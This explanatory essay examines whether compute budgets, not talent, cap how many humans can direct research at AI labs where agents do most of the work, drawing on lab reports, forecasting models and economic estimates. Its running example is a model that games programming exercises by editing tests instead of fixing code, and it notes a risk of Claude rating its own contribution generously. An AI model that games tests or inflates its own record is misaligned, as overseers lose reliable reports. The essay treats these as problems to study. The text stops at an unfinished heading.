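# Compute budgets as the limit on how many humans can direct AI research

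## What does a human research director do when AI systems do most of the research work?

In a laboratory where AI systems do most of the work, a human research director chooses what a line of research investigates, how to use its computing power and when to stop it. The role is taking shape at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Until recently, their researchers wrote their own code, started their own experiments and read the results themselves. AI agents now do a growing part of that work. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a code editor and a command line to work through a task in many steps without a person typing instructions for each one. Examples include the coding agents Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic.

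A human research director's role is comparable to that of the head of a large biology laboratory, who may not have touched a pipette for years but still picks the questions, divides the grant money and closes down projects that go nowhere. In AI, the equivalent of bench work is mostly programming and looking after long computer jobs, which agents are taking on. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* makes a similar distinction between engineering, which covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training of a model, and research, which covers making the decisions.

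### One experiment, from question to decision

Suppose a researcher notices that a new model cheats on programming exercises by editing the tests instead of fixing the faulty program. She suspects the model learned this in training because some exercises rewarded it for passing the tests by any means. To find out, she could train one copy of a small model on the old exercises and another on a corrected set where the tests can't be edited, then count how often each copy cheats on exercises it has never seen.

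Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, divides research work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on its own research staff, uses these phases to sort the text that the company's agents produced between January and August. A follow-up published on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, adds estimates of how often agents finish particular kinds of task without help. Together, the two reports show fairly well which parts of the work still involve people.

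A research director first decides which questions to study. Someone has to judge that the cheating question deserves an answer ahead of other questions that would use the same machines, and today that person is nearly always human. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, even though their output grew in every category over those eight months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a choice between two projects can fit into one sentence and barely affect a word count. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions, which covered programming work generally and not just AI research, and attributed each decision to either the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done)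 but only 20% of the execution decisions.

The director then designs the experiment, deciding how large the small model should be, how many copies are needed to rule out luck, and what result would show that the suspicion was wrong. Agents can suggest answers, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists experiment planning and research judgement among the weaknesses that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's staff find that the agents don't have enough of what researchers call "research taste", the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth the resources they use.

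AI systems contribute more to research ideas than they used to. OpenAI asked researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff working on pre-training (the first and longest stage of training, on very large amounts of data) credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, an AI agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), one researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex proposed a change to it. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are recollections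 from a small number of interviews, and people may well overstate their own contributions.

The researcher would then have an agent write the corrected exercises, the training script and the code that counts the cheating. TechRadar reports that between August and October, agents finished an estimated 43% of research infrastructure tasks unaided. The rate was 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The corrected exercises are an environment of this kind, so she should expect to step in more often than not on this part of the job.

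Agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. OpenAI estimates that they launched runs successfully 35% of the time and monitored runs already under way successfully 79% of the time. Researchers were glad to give up monitoring, which means watching, often overnight, for crashes, numbers that stop improving and signs that the model is learning something odd.

After the run, someone has to interpret the counts. For example, the second copy might cheat less only because it has become worse at programming overall. According to TechRadar's account of the same months, agents completed 58% of analysis tasks and 69% of communication tasks, such as writing up findings. The failures can be hard to spot, because work that looks finished sometimes contains mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. OpenAI's interviewees complained of "AI slop" and wanted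 to check agents' work closely before running anything at a larger scale.

The researcher then decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test on a bigger model, or argue that the company should use the corrected exercises in its main training run. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

### Two kinds of computing power

The cheating experiment uses computing power, or compute, in two ways. *Experiment compute* is what a laboratory uses to train and test models in order to learn something. In this experiment, it is the hours on specialised chips used to train the two copies and measure how they behave. It excludes the long run that produces a model for sale and the power that answers customers' questions. *Agent inference compute* is the power that runs the agents while they write the code, watch the training and draft the write-up. ("Inference" means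 running a trained model, as opposed to training it.) It has become a visible expense. At OpenAI's list prices, it came to about $2,400 a day for the company's median researcher in October.

An experiment that needs very little agent inference compute may still need a great deal of experiment compute. An agent can write a training script in minutes, and the script can then occupy a large bank of chips for days, so laboratories try to learn what they can before they commit to a large run. Ted Moskovitz leads a team at Anthropic that works almost entirely on this. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he describes the team's job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

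### How far the change has gone

At the start of 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. Until June the agents' total running time across the research organisation was below the total working time of its people. By mid-August OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. That total adds up the time of all the agents, which often run in parallel, and of the subagents they start.

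The company gave a figure of 5.7 for October, but this has a different denominator from August's 3.1. The August figure is per workday of human labour, while the October figure, as Infobae notes, is per researcher per calendar day, including weekends. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day is roughly eight per day worked, so the increase was probably larger than the rise from 3.1 to 5.7. On the October measure, agent time had grown elevenfold since May.

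Success rates are more informative than running time, because an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These hours indicate how difficult the tasks are for a person and don't measure how long the agents took.

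Some of that rise may have little to do with better models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, and researchers who have learned what an agent does well will give it more of that work. The rates also cover only the tasks that someone chose to delegate. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. The report also included work done with human help, and a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

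Even at face value, 35% means that about two in three tasks of half a day to a day still fail without help, and a line of research lasts months. A researcher at OpenAI today therefore directs several agents at once but also spends a good part of the day helping them when they get stuck. OpenAI described what it had reached by September as an automated research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

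Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of all the company's research and development AI performs, including work that no one thought of as a task to delegate. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work had reached at least the collaborating level. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

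The 26% figure is uncertain. Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, weighted tasks by the human working time they represent, and relied on Claude for some of the ratings. If Claude graded its own contribution generously, the result would be too high. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Generous grading alone is unlikely to explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the grading itself changed, but it could have inflated the 26% figure.

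There is little outside evidence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. But it ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, as The Rundown AI reports.

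At AL4 on Anthropic's scale, people still write the high-level prompt and supervise. Only at AL5 would the system also find the problem and decide what work it requires, which is most of what a director does. Even people who do this now are unsure whether humans will keep that part. One of OpenAI's interviewees had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

### Directing, reviewing and managing

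A *research direction* is a line of inquiry with its own question, experiments and budget. For example, the study of cheating would count as one if it had its own compute budget and a planned series of experiments, rather than a single test run on an idle machine. A *research director* is the human who makes the choices for a research direction while AI agents carry out most of the work.

Directing research means deciding what to study, and it is easily confused with reviewing. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer could stop a bad change, but she did not choose the problem, and her approval started no new line of work. Staff who read the agent transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring system escalates are also reviewers. A laboratory could employ many reviewers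 and have only a handful of people who decide what it studies.

Managing staff, which means hiring people, judging their work and settling their disagreements, is a separate job from directing research. In a laboratory of humans, a director almost always had to do both, because a researcher who wanted ten experiments done at once needed other people to do them. Agents reduce that need, so a director who uses them may have nobody to manage. Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

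A director has a *meaningful role* if her choices change which experiments the laboratory runs. If the same jobs would have run on the same machines even if she had chosen differently, she is a director in name only. This is true of a director with no compute, however good her ideas are, and of one who only signs off on plans that the agents would have followed anyway.

The claim examined here is that once AI agents can do most research work, the number of humans who can meaningfully direct research at a laboratory depends on its supply of compute for experiments, not its supply of capable people. If so, a safety team's compute budget would limit how many people could direct its research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, however many were qualified and willing.

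## Why would compute, rather than the supply of people, set the number of directors?

The argument that compute would set the number of directors has no standard version. Its steps come from forecasting models, interviews and economic papers, most of which are about how fast AI could progress if AI systems did the research. The argument is roughly that agents make research easy to carry out, but testing an idea still takes experiment compute. A research direction with too little compute produces results that nobody can learn from, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of experiment compute can pursue only a limited number of directions. If each direction has one director, the compute budget also limits the number of directors.

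Hardware influenced the choice of research topics long before agents existed. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), a study of how AI research came to depend on specialised chips, notes that some researchers liken available compute to a lottery that decides which directions scientists pursue. Agents may change how many people get to choose a direction.

### Cheap execution

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, describes an extreme case in which the agents that carry out research need little compute. With its "superhuman coder", a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The definition covers programming and running experiments, but not thinking them up or ranking them by importance.

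Today's agents are far from that, as the failure rates at OpenAI show, but they already do well-bounded work cheaply. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the experimental judgement of 20 AI models with that of 24 human experts while keeping programming skill out of the comparison. Each participant described experiments in words, and the same coding agent programmed and ran them on one H100, a chip widely used in AI. The experts could therefore run a series of experiments without writing any code. An attempt by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

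Agent inference compute and experiment compute may come from the same stock of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat the two as separate inputs to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only agent inference compute and leaves the division of compute among its uses to future work. If a laboratory with 10,000 chips used 5% of them for agents, as in the AI 2027 definition, it would still have 9,500 for experiments. But it may want to use more on agents. When Jaffe and Sherburn made a model think for longer between experiments, it seemed to need less experiment compute for the same result, by a factor of 1.38, while the total cost of an attempt rose by 53%. The confidence interval for that factor was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

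### Experiments still need chips

The most direct support for this step comes from people who run experiments professionally. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, while compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. The copies would run on separate chips and use none of the compute for experiments.

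Labour grows 900-fold in this scenario, but the researchers guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of tasks was already waiting for compute. Another said abundant labour could improve many things, such as the choice of training data and the details of a model's architecture, but each change would still need compute for testing.

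The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks, and took place in March 2024, before agents were part of daily work. But more recent work reaches similar conclusions. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, further gains in automated coding matter less and less as the limited supply of experiment compute slows progress. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, if compute is fixed, progress can have a maximum speed no matter how many AI researchers are added. That maximum depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute.

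OpenAI also calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. An episode from August gives some idea of the demand for its chips. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the share of chips going to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other jobs ready to run, though the figures don't show how useful those jobs were.

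*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) provides evidence that compute is not always the limit. Agents carried out research projects from start to finish on modest graphics cards, and eight of the projects were then repeated on much more powerful H100s. The papers did not get consistently better, and the average score from one automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that poor experiment design, not compute, limited the agents. That is a fair conclusion about agents working alone, but it is weaker evidence about a laboratory with good human directors, because they would contribute the experiment design that the agents lacked.

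Compute would also matter less if researchers could predict results instead of running experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each and from earlier results in the same series. Guessing that each score will match the previous one gives a baseline error, and random variation sets a minimum error. Models have closed about half the gap between the two, and would close 90% of it by about October 2030 if the trend continued. These experiments were small and had clean scores, so the results of large training runs may be harder to predict. Good forecasts would also mainly let researchers skip experiments with obvious results, so they would still need compute for the uncertain ones, from which a director learns most.

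### Budgets too small to learn from

One chip and a very small model might not be enough for the director to find out why a model cheats on programming exercises. The small model might be too weak to discover that it can edit the tests. Neither copy would then cheat, and she would learn nothing about the cause.

Forethought's interviewees gave examples of methods that fail at small scale but work at larger scale. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which helped turn language models into usable chatbots, may do nothing for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, even though it works on the much larger GPT-3 and GPT-4. A team that had only enough compute for models of GPT-2's size might have dropped the method.

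Chance is another reason for a minimum budget. Two training runs with identical settings can give different results because of random differences in how they start. The strongest human participants in TasteVal measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Uncertainty falls only with the square root of the number of runs. If the director needs 5 runs of each copy to detect a 10-point drop in the rate of cheating, she needs about 20 of each to detect a 5-point drop.

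The minimum depends on the question. In TasteVal, people and models made measurable progress using at most 40 hours on a single H100, which costs about $100 at the study's assumed price of $2.50 an hour. One task was to select training text in nine languages for a model with 33.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. However, Jaffe and Sherburn accepted a task only if an expert could do much better than a naive solution within that budget, so their results don't establish how common it is for worthwhile questions to need very little compute, only that some do. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that fine-tuning, or adapting a model after its main training, was limited more by a shortage of talent than of compute. One forecaster in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* expects that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could shift towards research directions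 that need less compute.

So no single minimum budget applies to all research, and even for one question, the value of a budget usually rises gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. A minimum budget is still useful as a rough estimate for comparing similar research directions.

### From directions to directors

To conclude that a limited number of directions means a limited number of human directors, we must also assume that people still choose the directions and that each direction has one person in charge.

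TasteVal casts some doubt on the assumption that people will keep choosing what to research. Jaffe and Sherburn measure "experimental taste" by compute efficiency, so a participant who reaches an expert's score in half the time on the same chip has twice the expert's taste. On this measure, Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. But participants received the problem to solve and, in the main test, a clear score to improve, so the benchmark didn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, which is the first thing a director does. The submissions also showed little originality, as none of those that the study classified, from models or experts, contained a component new to the literature.

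If AI systems also became better at choosing problems, a laboratory with plenty of compute might employ no human directors. The compute budget therefore sets the maximum number of human directors a laboratory could support, but it could employ far fewer.

### The arithmetic

The formula below is a simplification made here to join these steps together, and none of the works named above publishes it. It uses three quantities, all measured in chips over the same period:

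- *C* is the laboratory's experiment compute.
- *c* is the minimum viable budget, the least compute with which a research direction can produce informative results.
- *s* is the span of direction, the most compute that one director can put to good use.

Suppose *n* directors share the compute equally, so that each has *C*/*n*. To use all the compute well, no director can have more than *s*, which means the laboratory needs at least *C*/*s* directors. For every role to be meaningful, no director can have less than *c*, which means it can support at most *C*/*c*:

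*C*/*s* ≤ *n* ≤ *C*/*c*

A hypothetical laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments. If each director needs at least 100 chips and can oversee at most 1,000, the laboratory needs at least 10 directors and can support at most 100.

| Directors | Chips each | Chips in good use | Meaningful roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
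| 200 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With five directors, the supply of capable people limits the laboratory. Each director has 2,000 chips but can use only 1,000 of them well, so half the compute sits idle or goes to experiments that nobody has thought about properly. Hiring a sixth director would put another 1,000 chips to good use, but buying more chips would achieve nothing.

With between 10 and 100 directors, the laboratory can use every chip well, so each new director takes compute from the others. Going from 10 directors to 40 cuts the average budget from 1,000 chips to 250. The extra people may still be worth having, since they bring different questions and may notice different mistakes. But they don't increase the number of chips in use, so a laboratory whose only goal is to use its hardware could stop hiring at 10.

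With more than 100 directors, some can't have a meaningful role. If 200 directors shared the chips equally, each would have 50, which is too few to learn anything. The laboratory would do better to give 100 of them the minimum, but the other 100 would then have no chips to run experiments.

Strictly, compute sets the number of directors only when more than *C*/*c* capable people want the job. If the invented laboratory could find only 40 such people, the shortage would limit it to 40 meaningful roles instead of 100. Compute would still determine how much each person could do.

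### What moves the limits

Better agents raise *s*, because a director who doesn't have to program or watch over experiments can handle more of them. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents and so let one research project productively use more compute at once. If *s* rose from 1,000 chips to 5,000, the invented laboratory would need two directors instead of ten. It could still support at most 100 directors, because agents that help a director handle more chips don't by themselves reduce the number of chips an informative experiment needs.

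There are limits to how far *s* can rise. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, while a longer period allows more rounds, and each round can build on the last. A director with ten times the chips can test ten times as many ideas today, but she still has to wait for the results before she can think of better ones.

The span also varies widely between people. In August, OpenAI's researchers at the 90th percentile of agent use spent more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher. Fortune (2026) interprets this as a few people being comfortable with many agents while most use them sparingly. Spending on agents isn't the same as experiment compute, and some heavy users may have jobs that suit agents better. But a gap that large suggests that few directors would have a span close to the average *s*.

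Growth in *C* raises both limits. With 20,000 chips, the laboratory would need at least 20 directors and could support up to 200, as long as *c* and *s* stayed the same.

The minimum budget per director may grow, because researchers may need larger experiments to understand the newest models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider the possibility that progress requires frontier-scale experiments, in which case adding chips doesn't remove the bottleneck. Suppose the laboratory's compute grew tenfold to 100,000 chips while the minimum budget grew tenfold to 1,000. The laboratory could still support at most 100 directors. If the span stayed at 1,000, it would now also need 100 directors to use its chips well, so the fewest it needed would equal the most it could support.

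Better judgement has the opposite effect because it lowers *c*. If a direction needs 100 chips for a month and better-designed experiments give the same answer 2.3 times as fast, it needs those chips for only about 13 days. Another direction could then use the chips for the rest of the month, and the ceiling over the month would rise from 100 directors to about 230.

The TasteVal result doesn't justify expecting a gain of that size. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tried versions that withheld the scoring method, so models had to invent their own measure of progress, as research directors usually do. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the scoring method available, so the comparison behind the lower figure is unfair to the model.

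### Unequal taste and the case for a few directors

In the middle range, a laboratory can give large compute budgets to a few directors or small ones to many. If some people have much better research taste than others, the laboratory has a reason to choose fewer directors with larger budgets.

Suppose that 10 of the 100 candidates in the invented laboratory have twice the taste of the other 90, so they learn two units from each chip while the others learn one. If all 100 get 100 chips each, the ten best learn 2,000 units and the rest learn 9,000, for a total of 11,000. If the ten best get 1,000 chips each and the others get none, the total is 20,000, almost twice as much, but 90 people lose their roles.

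However, this assumes that a director's thousandth chip is as useful as her first. She probably runs her best experiments first, so she gets less from each extra chip. Suppose her results grow with the square root of her compute, so that four times the chips yield twice the results. Sharing the chips equally among 100 people now produces 1,100 units, while giving them all to the best ten produces about 632. Giving the ten all the chips would produce more only if they had at least a little over four times the taste of the others.

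The argument for concentration therefore depends on how much taste varies between directors compared with how quickly a direction runs out of good experiments. There is little evidence on either. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. In that case, a director who can recognise them is worth a lot of compute. Another thought that near-perfect selection of experiments would be little better than what competent researchers already do, which would make the differences between good directors small.

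In an essay on the economics of superstar AI researchers, Epoch AI explains that a small advantage in quality is so valuable in some jobs because quantity can't easily make up for it, just as several slower sprinters can't replace one fast one. Research only partly fits this. Ten ordinary directors may never find the idea that one exceptional director would have had, but they can cover ten questions, and some questions need patience more than brilliance.

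Concentration of compute could also reinforce itself. *Research is exploration*, an essay on how researchers learn, argues that research taste comes from experience with experiments, not from general talent. A director with 1,000 chips sees many more results in a year than one with 100, so her judgement should improve faster. By the next budget round she may deserve her larger share even if she was no better to begin with. The laboratory would then have trouble telling whether it had picked the right people, because the others never had the same chance to learn.

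### Shared runs and shared models

Some projects are too large for one person to direct. Suppose a training run needs 4,000 chips and no director can put more than 1,000 to good use. The minimum budget is then larger than the span, and the formula contradicts itself. It implies that a laboratory with 10,000 chips needs at least 10 directors but can support at most two. The contradiction comes from assuming one director per direction. The laboratory can support two such runs, and each needs four people, so eight people could have meaningful roles. The four people on each run might divide up the decisions, with one choosing the data, another designing the rewards, a third testing for dangerous behaviour and a fourth deciding when to stop.

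Whether all eight roles are meaningful depends on how the laboratory makes decisions. If the person testing for dangerous behaviour can have the run changed or stopped, her choices matter as much as anyone's. If she only advises a lead who makes every decision, that run has one director and three advisers. The four people on a run also depend on one another much more than the directors of separate projects do. OpenAI notes that a failure at any step of adding an improvement to one of its main models can hold up the whole process.

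Many directors can also share one experiment. Suppose a laboratory with 10,000 chips uses 4,000 to train a model, and each director then needs only 20 to study it. The remaining 6,000 chips could support 300 directors. If each director had to train a separate copy, the laboratory could support only two. Sharing lowers the minimum budget per person because training the model takes far more chips than studying it.

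Most of the 300, however, could choose only which tests to run on the finished model, not how to train it. That would be enough for some questions. A director could, for example, count how often the model cheats on programming exercises, or look for signs inside the model that it is about to cheat. But to find out whether the old exercises caused the cheating, she would need the chips to train a second model on the corrected ones.

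## How far can more research labour make up for a shortage of compute?

A shortage of chips need not limit the number of research directors if a laboratory can make up for it with more thinking. Someone who reasons carefully before each run may need fewer runs, and agents can supply a great deal of reasoning. Economists have standard formulas for how far one input can replace another, and several people have applied them to AI research, mostly to forecast an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster. Their estimates of what extra labour could achieve on a fixed stock of chips range from almost nothing to gains without limit.

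### A formula for trading labour against chips

A production function is a formula that turns amounts of input into an amount of output. Here the output *Y* is the speed of research progress, and the inputs are compute *C* and labour *L*, which covers the thinking and programming of both people and agents. All three equal 1 for the laboratory as it is today. The simplest version raises each input to a power (written ^) and multiplies the results:

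*Y* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

The exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, are illustrative. They add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. If labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same, progress becomes about 12.6 times as fast (100^0.55). Another hundredfold rise multiplies the speed by 12.6 again. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but still adds something.

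Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas function, and it is a special case of a more general formula that also allows the gains to stop:

*Y* = (*a* × *C*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), and the function is called "constant elasticity of substitution" because this value is the same for any mix of inputs. In effect, the formula averages the two inputs, and a lower ρ keeps that average closer to the scarcer one.

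An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1. With equal weights, the formula becomes:

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*C* + 0.5/*L*)

If compute stays at 1 and labour grows a hundredfold, progress is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98, times as fast. Unlimited labour would reduce the second term to zero, leaving 1/0.5, so progress could never go more than twice as fast. The table gives the speed for other elasticities, with equal weights and fixed compute.

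| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits progress however much labour is added. There is no such ceiling if the elasticity is above 1, which makes them substitutes. An elasticity of exactly 1 is the Cobb-Douglas case. Much of the debate is about whether the elasticity for AI research is slightly or far below 1.

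### What four companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* was a first attempt to measure this elasticity at AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the years they list add up to only 25.

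Their method relies on prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants the most research for its money buys more compute per researcher. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company doubles its compute per researcher when the elasticity is 1, but changes nothing when it is 0, because each researcher then needs the same amount of compute at any price. The elasticity is therefore the slope of log compute per researcher against log relative wages.

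The data involved a lot of guesswork. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a financial data company, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and OpenAI's first three, and from job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company had probably used, adjusted for how many calculations they perform.

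Compute for research was the roughest figure. Whitfill and Wu added up the estimated compute used to train each company's notable models in a year, then assumed that research used a third as much. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year.

They then estimated the elasticity twice, measuring compute first in raw calculations and then in frontier-scale experiments, meaning the number of times a company could repeat its largest training runs with its research compute. They used the second measure because useful tests of new methods may have to grow as the newest models grow. The table gives the results, with standard errors in brackets.

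| Data | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

An elasticity of 2.58 would mean that labour can easily replace compute. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. When Whitfill and Wu also allowed for errors in their data, the standard errors grew to 0.66 and 0.42, but the two main estimates were still far apart.

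Whether people seem able to replace compute depends on whether compute is measured in calculations or in experiments. Suppose wages stay level, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest training run grows a thousandfold. Measured in calculations, compute is now ten times cheaper, so a company that buys far more of it seems to be replacing people with chips. But one experiment at the scale of the largest run now costs a hundred times as much. If people could easily replace such experiments, the company would economise on them and hire more staff. Real companies instead spend a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as one would expect if people couldn't replace the experiments.

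Both estimates have serious weaknesses. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run never changes, so the data provide little evidence of what running more of them would achieve. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

They also point out a problem with the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the elasticity, but the elasticity changes completely. The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Whitfill and Wu describe that result as qualitatively similar to the others, but 0.89 is below 1, while 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a very high one, at about 325 times today's speed.

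When the two posted an earlier version on a discussion forum, readers raised further objections. One calculated that their method put the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, whereas the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. The two replied that an error of constant size wouldn't change the slope. That is correct, but nobody knows whether the error was constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which is far from one part research to three parts training.

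Another reader doubted that AI companies spend in the balanced way the method requires. Anthropic appeared to spend much more on compute than on staff, even though extra researchers would probably have helped it more than extra chips. A company that can't hire good people fast enough might do this whatever the elasticity is. A third objection was that better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the real price of compute had fallen further than chip prices had. Correcting for that lowers the raw-compute estimate.

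Whitfill and Wu also wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and six others, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The group says it is still unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs, the question on which the two estimates disagree. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

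### What five researchers expected

Forethought's interviews come close to such a survey. The overall answer was that 30 copies of every employee, thinking 30 times as fast, would make progress 2 to 20 times faster, but the interviewees disagreed widely. One thought that three years of normal progress would still take two years, while another thought that 60 years of progress would take three.

They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would shrink or grow. One expected progress to be ten times as fast at first, but only about three times as fast over a decade's worth of progress. Another expected it to be three times as fast at first and five to ten times as fast over the longer stretch. The speed-up might shrink if a laboratory quickly used up the improvements it could make without more chips, or grow if the laboratory needed time to learn how to use so much labour.

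The interviewees' answers can be converted into values for the formula's parameters, though neither they nor Forethought did this. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a 900-fold rise in labour makes progress 2 times as fast if labour's exponent is 0.10, and 20 times as fast if it is 0.44. The illustrative exponent of 0.55 would give 42 times, about twice the most optimistic answer. In the equal-weights version, 2 to 20 times corresponds to elasticities from about 0.5 to 0.93, all below 1. But a single answer isn't enough to work out both the weight and the elasticity, and the formula treats 30 times the speed as the same as 30 times the people.

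All five were guessing about a laboratory that nobody has seen, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

### Would extra labour help as much as lost labour would hurt?

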